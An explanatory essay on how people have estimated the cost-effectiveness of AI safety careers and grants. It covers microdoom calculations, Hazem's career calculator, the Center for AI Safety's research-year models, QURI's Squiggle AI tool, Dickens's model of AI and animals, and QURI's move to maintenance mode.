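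Sempere's middle inputs for technical AI safety imply only about 2 microdooms per person, mainly because he doubted that the whole field had reduced risk by more than 2 percentage points. The microdooms model also puts a far higher price on a microdoom than Sempere does. To compare it with health charities, the model counts a microdoom as 8,000 present lives at $5,000 each, or $40 million. At Sempere's ambitious threshold, a donor should hope to buy one for $54,000.

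The objection that average impact overstates marginal impact came up in 2022, in response to a Google Sheet by Jordan Taylor. Taylor gave AI alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work mattered, then divided by their expected number. A commenter pointed out that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. The commenter proposed assuming that each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, perhaps 5–10%. If R is the remaining risk, k the share removed per doubling and E the effort so far, one more unit of effort removes approximately:

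R × −ln(1 − k) / (E × ln 2)

Taylor added a correction for diminishing returns to the sheet. Another commenter doubted that anyone could know the shape of the curve, since returns may increase when a well-organised group achieves what no individual could. Even with the correction, a career doesn't look negligible. Assuming a 20% risk and using headcount as a proxy for effort, the next person to join a field of 350 averts 42 microdooms if each doubling of effort cuts the remaining risk by 5%, and 87 if it cuts it by 10%. In a field of 1,100, these figures fall to 13 and 28.

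*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), a career calculator that Hazem built in Google Sheets as a first-year university student, estimates that the field has about 1,100 people. It uses a default of 5% per doubling. In its example, a student graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives. Because new researchers produce less, those years count as 1.7 years of average work, added to about 15,000 years from the whole field. Hazem assumed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, treated 30% of the student's contribution as counterfactual, and put 90 billion present and future lives at stake. At $4,000 per life, the career was worth $13.6 million. Matching that would take donations of about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities, because Hazem discounted those donations for the chance that AGI would soon make them redundant or useless.

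Multiplying the stated inputs gives about $7 million, half the published total. In a comment, Hazem mentions 7% per doubling instead of 5%, which would raise the result only to about $10 million. Hazem also made a larger mistake in the other direction, attributing the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, until one of its members pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Using 25% with nothing else changed would multiply the value of the career by 33. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

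The calculator compares a career with donations to global health, so a student can't use it to choose between doing safety research and earning money to fund it. Several commenters asked for a comparison of those two options, which Hazem had avoided because the intended readers believed in global health charities but doubted the risk from AI.

### Counting research instead of risk

In a review of methods for SoGive, Sempere gave direct estimates of risk reduction a "maybe" and estimates of intermediate outputs, such as research papers, a "yes". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had used intermediate outputs in 2023, when it published models of programmes that draw people into AI safety. The models run on purpose-built public code and count quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, which means making AI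 systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

The modellers counted a professor as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. They treated research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI system) as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. They then estimated what participants would produce with and without each programme, took the difference, and discounted later research by 20% a year.

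A social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, was by far the most cost-effective by these estimates. It cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million. The estimates per $1 million were 3,300 for a workshop at the same conference, 170 for funding a talented scientist for a year, and 140 for a student group. One reader of the code was surprised that the social was estimated to add about half a research year per attendee, and noticed that the code seemed to divide by 400 attendees although its own distribution averaged 312.

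If a quality-adjusted research year reduced risk as much as a year of work in Sempere's model, the social would have cost about $9,000 per basis point, hundreds of times less than his ambitious threshold. The Center didn't propose this conversion, and it warned that socials are hard to scale up. Still, a result this good suggests that an input is too favorable. The most likely one is the relevance of each line of research, because the Center found that switching between two plausible views of it could change a programme's impact more than a thousandfold. Quality-adjusted research years also don't count the work of lobbyists or politicians, so they can't be used to compare research with policy work.

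In 2022, QURI offered outsiders prizes for estimating the value of the ten career paths ranked highest by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Entrants could use any tool. One asked several organisations about operations staff and concluded that an extra hour of their work was worth 4.5 to 13 hours of the work they supported. Another estimated that someone offered a grantmaking job would direct an extra $5.7 million, in Open Philanthropy's terms, and converted this to basis points. A third built an economic model in the statistical language R, which gave 99.7% confidence that one more person would do more good by expanding effective altruism than by reducing existential risk directly. That figure doesn't include the chance that the model itself is wrong, which the judges thought was the most likely way for the conclusion to be wrong.

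The judges, who included Sempere, liked the strategies but found most of the entries far from complete. They thought much work remained before such estimates could guide a decision, and admitted that they had underestimated the difficulty. None of the five entries they described estimated the value of a career in technical AI safety research.

### Whether safety work lowers the risk

A range of "0.01% to 2%" for the risk that the field has removed and a formula in which every doubling of effort lowers the risk both exclude the possibility that the field has increased risk. Sempere chose to model only the positive side of AI safety work, but he wasn't sure that the overall effect was positive. By warning that AI will be powerful, safety advocates may have encouraged less scrupulous people to build it. He notes that the rationality community, which overlaps with effective altruism, was involved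 in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success drew imitators.

Sempere offers donors three responses. They can fund only work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, although this too might draw attention to AI. They can accept some chance that a grant will do harm and lower their estimates to match. Or they can reason that AI already gets so much attention that further warnings do little damage. The last response is the most persuasive for new grants, but it addresses only the worry about drawing attention to AI.

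Commenters on Hazem's calculator described other ways that safety work could do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the hard part is having a positive impact at all, because worthless research distracts people and exaggerated progress gives them false hope. Michael Dickens, who also published a model in 2026, believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Dickens was less sure that work on current systems also crowds out research that will matter more later.

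Hazem hadn't considered that safety work might increase risk, and suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8% per doubling instead of 10%, so the career loses only a fifth of its value. If the two chances were equal, the career would be worth nothing. Dickens replied that before starting a career in the field, people should be able to explain why past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it, and that this matters more than adjusting the inputs. Taylor had answered a similar worry in 2022 by saying that the harms would have to be very large to outweigh a real chance of preventing extinction. But if safety work can also make extinction more likely, the stakes are just as large for the harm as for the benefit, so their size doesn't show which effect is larger.

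The Rethink Priorities software includes the possibility of harm from the start. By default, a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. Under these defaults, the possibility of harm lowers the expected benefit by only about 13%, and the expected effect stays positive unless the chance of a good effect falls below about 23%. However, Rethink Priorities found that when the model allowed for a long future, the simulated mean for such projects swung between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 draws to the next, and settled only after billions of draws.

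## Who used the models, and what AI-written models changed

Swings like these would matter to a grantmaker who relied on such a model. It is hard to tell how many did, because most of the evidence comes from Gooen, who built the tools. When asked for standout successes, he said the largest was a Global Unified Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at the fund, did much of the estimating. The project ended when FTX collapsed.

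Gooen dated this work to 2023, which must be a mistake. The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away $100 million to $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and Aschenbrenner signed their statement, *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022). The analysis therefore dates from those nine months. The Future Fund, QURI's most ambitious user, had also given QURI $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. The payment confirms that the two organisations were linked, but not that the analysis changed any grant.

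Gooen also reported several users inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to reduce existential risk. Most of their work was private, and he wasn't sure how much he could disclose. Usage figures add little, because much of the modelling happened in Squiggle's public editor, where QURI couldn't measure activity well, and organisations tended to build a batch of models and then leave them alone for months. Guesstimate remained much more popular than Squiggle, though its use was slowly declining. Gooen found these results less impressive than he would have liked. He thought an ordinary web application with the same record would count as a minor success of uncertain cost-effectiveness, but he valued Squiggle more as an experiment.

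### The models CEA published

CEA runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum. Its published models are about its own operations. *How expensive is leaving your org?* (McCurdy and West, 2023) presents a short model that adds up what an organisation loses when an employee leaves: the time spent on hiring, the months the post is empty, and the months the replacement needs to catch up. McCurdy hoped the model would make people think harder before changing jobs.

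In November 2023 CEA, which expected to be $3.6 million short in 2024, used Squiggle to support a request for money. Ben West, its interim chief executive, published two models comparing CEA with EA Funds, which includes the LTFF. One compared the staff time CEA had spent on a biosecurity event with a hypothetical LTFF grant for a similar workshop, and CEA came out slightly ahead. The other compared CEA's digest of Forum posts with summaries that EA Funds had paid an outsider to write. CEA came out ahead again, but by then EA Funds considered that grant too weak to fund. West warned that reasonable changes to the inputs could shift the results more than tenfold, and that CEA staff had done most of the modelling because EA Funds had little time for it.

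West expected new donations to pay for things like an organiser in Boston and travel grants for conferences, which neither model covered. Sempere objected in the comments that an estimate covering $11,000 a year of digest writing couldn't justify an online team costing $2 million a year. West replied that the Forum had no room for $2 million in new donations, and that he had picked projects with an easily comparable EA Funds grant. CEA (2023) put a shorter version of the appeal on its own website, without the models.

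### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Donors outside these organisations can't see private estimates, and on the EA Forum they have asked more than once why nobody publishes them. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) complained that funders in effect told people to "just trust us". Gooen answered that a few large funders supplied most of the money and had shown little interest in paying for evaluation. He also thought the field was too friendly for candid criticism. The pseudonymous user Larks, who had reviewed AI alignment charities every year until 2021, described the job as a huge amount of somewhat painful work that helped an unknown number of people.

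A user called CEvans thought the lack of feedback on existential risk was a more basic obstacle. Without that feedback, any evaluation would rest on hidden assumptions from its author's worldview, so donors could do no better than judge people's track records and reasoning. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, replied that projects have earlier steps that people can test, such as whether a monitoring system recognises a known virus. CEvans accepted this for biosecurity, but pointed out that estimating the resulting reduction in extinction risk takes several more guesses that nobody can test.

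Thomas Larsen, a guest fund manager at the LTFF, wanted the numbers anyway and offered two examples. A campaign to regulate the training of advanced AI might have a 4% chance of getting a law passed, and the law might cut the risk by one percentage point, which makes 400 microdooms. For a year of research by an average MATS trainee, Larsen assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that alignment was half of what survival required. This gives 1.7 microdooms. Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and thought ten hours' work on each could narrow them a lot. He also noted that a badly written law might raise the risk by five points. If one law in six were that bad, the campaign's expected benefit would be zero. Ten hours' work could improve the 4% estimate, since there are historical base rates for it, but it's less clear how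 much it would improve an estimate of the chance that the law is badly written.

The question came up again in September 2025, when Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for estimates such as "$10 million to this organisation would reduce extinction risk by 0.01–0.1%". Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his own research on where to give, answered that nobody could produce such figures with close to GiveWell's rigour. He said rough versions would need made-up inputs that readers would dispute, but he still considered them underrated. He first wrote that nobody had tried, then corrected himself when another user mentioned Sempere's 2021 evaluations. Since even Dickens had overlooked them, they probably hadn't reached many donors.

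Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, gave further reasons in a personal capacity. Estimates in AI safety go out of date quickly, because a research direction can lose favour within a few years and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. GiveWell, by contrast, can use a trial that took eight years. Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would respond to the estimates, and that comparing safety groups with GiveWell's charities raises hard questions about population ethics and how many beings the future will contain.

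The point about donors is partly circular, since one participant in the 2023 discussion gave the lack of an evaluator as a reason for not donating to longtermist causes. The point about speed is stronger, but it applies mainly to slow evaluations, because someone can update a short model the day after an election.

Some funders make estimates for their own clients. A user called aog, writing on behalf of Longview Philanthropy, said that Longview advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs somewhat from GiveWell's. The comment doesn't mention Squiggle or Guesstimate, so it doesn't show whether Longview uses either tool. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, thought that Longview and Open Philanthropy had little incentive to publish, since they would get their money either way and publishing would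 expose them to criticism. Manifund later published an analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety, but in April 2026 Austin said it had nothing else planned.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested making estimates conditional on a stated worldview. A Squiggle model allows this, because readers can replace the author's inputs with their own. But they first have to understand the code, and QURI had found that even skilled experts struggled with the programming and often made mistakes.

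### Squiggle AI

QURI's answer was to have a language model write the code. Gooen (2025), in *Introducing Squiggle AI*, described a tool that turns a plain request into a Squiggle model, usually 100 to 200 lines long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, did the writing, with about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of notes on the language to guide it. The process has four steps:

1. Write a first version of the model from the user's request.
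2. Run the code and fix errors until it works.
3. Look at the results, and change the model if a test fails or an output seems suspicious.
4. Improve the layout and documentation.

Users choose how often to repeat the last two steps. A full run took 20 seconds to 3 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.35. Gooen's modelling time fell from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. The 20 or so people at QURI's workshops strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand. Use outside the team was small at launch, with 30 people making 168 runs over the preceding months. QURI later switched to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

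These steps catch broken code but not wrong inputs. The tool didn't search the web, and QURI had no quantitative measure of its accuracy. Gooen warned that it left out important considerations and that its estimates were often highly overconfident, even though the prompts included warnings against this. One example valued the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, a very narrow range for something nobody has measured. Different runs of the same request often produced very different results, so he advised generating two to four models and then heavily changing the inputs. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but they may also agree because the same language model wrote them all and would repeat its own biases.

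Gooen later gave language models a larger role by having them write all of LongtermWiki, an online reference work on AI risk and effective altruism. Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* calls it his main project in 2026. Gooen cautioned that any uncited percentage there might be a guess by Claude.

### Dickens's model of AI and animals

Dickens used Squiggle AI to write the code for a model he published in 2026. He wrote the outline it worked from, corrected and improved the code, and chose every input himself.

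The model compares spending a dollar on alignment in general, which Dickens defines as getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal without killing everyone, with spending it on making an aligned AI care about animals. He had sketched the argument for the second in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025). If an aligned AI has a 20% chance of being bad for animals, the next dollar may do more good on that problem, because it receives far less than 20% as much money as AI safety.

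In the model, a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the cost of solving the problem. Money spent on animals is wasted if nobody solves alignment, or if an aligned AI would have treated animals well anyway.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that someone solves alignment | 12% |
| Chance that an aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is to solve | 3 to 30 |
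| Field-building multiplier, for animal work only | 1 to 10 |
| Badness of the bad outcome for animals, relative to the goodness of the good one | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The 12% comes from a second model, which draws the cost of alignment from between $1 billion and $1 trillion and counts how often total spending exceeds it. The multiplier represents the people and money that early work attracts to a new field, and Dickens set it by intuition. The first result follows from the means of the inputs:

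progress per dollar, animals ÷ alignment = 12.1 × 4.0 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

Dickens reports a ratio of 1.7, with a 90% interval of 0.22 to 5.1. But if the two ranges are lognormal, the median ratio is about 1.1, and animal work is better in only about 53% of draws.

This ratio compares progress on two problems that may not matter equally, so Dickens also compared how much each dollar helps animals. General alignment work helps them too, because in the model an aligned AI has a 70% chance of being good for them. Animal work does 2.7 times as much good for animals per dollar, with an interval of 0.34 to 7.9. The comparison ignores everything alignment does for humans, so it gives a lower bound on the value of alignment work.

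Fixing the field-building multiplier at 1 reverses the second result, making alignment 1.5 times as cost-effective for animals. The lead therefore depends on one intuitive guess with a mean of 4. Other inputs matter almost as much. Dickens said he would probably have put the chance of solving alignment nearer 20%, which would raise the ratio from 2.7 to 4.5. Using the 80% from his original argument instead of 70% would lower it to about 1.5. The essay *I used to think aligned ASI would be good* argues that current methods of training values into AI systems lock those values in, which is a reason to go below 70%. At 50%, the ratio would be above 6.

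Dickens considers the badness of the bad outcome the biggest uncertainty. He writes that a future full of suffering wild animals might be 100 times as bad as an ordinary good future is good, which would make animal work look much more cost-effective. If the bad future is b times as bad as the good one is good, an aligned AI is worth 0.7 − 0.3b to animals on average. This value is negative when b exceeds about 2.3, so general alignment work then harms animals in expectation, and a ratio between the two kinds of work is no longer meaningful.

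He also acknowledges that the inputs are not independent. He believes that today's main approaches to alignment will probably fail, and would probably be bad for animals if they worked. This belief is reflected in both his low chance of solving alignment (12%) and his high chance of a good default (70%). Suppose the belief has an even chance of being right, and that the two chances are 4% and 90% if it is right, and 20% and 50% if it is wrong. The averages are still 12% and 70%, but the chance that animal work is needed and can succeed rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, which would lift the first ratio from 1.7 to about 2.5. Leaving out the correlation therefore understates the case for animal work.

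Dickens had expected animal work to come out moderately ahead, and it did. His top priority is a ban on building superintelligent AI until someone can show that it is safe. He already thought that campaigning for a pause was better than further alignment research, but was unsure how it compared with animal work. Since the model gave animal work no dramatic lead over alignment, he concluded "by the transitive property" that the pause campaign beats both. The ranking alone doesn't support that conclusion, because if animal work is 1.7 or 2.7 times as good as alignment research, the pause campaign has to beat alignment research by more than that, and the model contains no estimate for the campaign. In his 2025 essay, Dickens admitted he had no strong argument that pause advocacy is the least bad plan.

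### QURI stops development

In June 2026, Gooen left QURI to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he explains that he had felt constrained by the budget for computing power and had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. After a lot of deliberation, he judged that the new job had the higher expected value, but he gives no calculation.

Funding had also been hard to find. Two funders interested in this kind of work, the Future Fund and a forecasting programme at Coefficient Giving, both closed fairly quickly, and most of the remaining effective altruist money went to areas such as technical AI safety and biosecurity. Gooen had tried to turn Guesstimate into a business but found the market too small. He doubted that Squiggle could support a large company either, especially as language models were becoming much more powerful.

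QURI now has no full-time employees. Gooen remains president of its board, and a few part-time contractors maintain Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub (the site where users store and share Squiggle models) and a document-checking tool called RoastMyPost. They will install security updates and review outside contributions when they can, but will make no major changes. Two older forecasting sites, Foretold and Metaforecast, had already stopped working and will formally close. QURI has enough committed funding to cover basic maintenance for at least four years.
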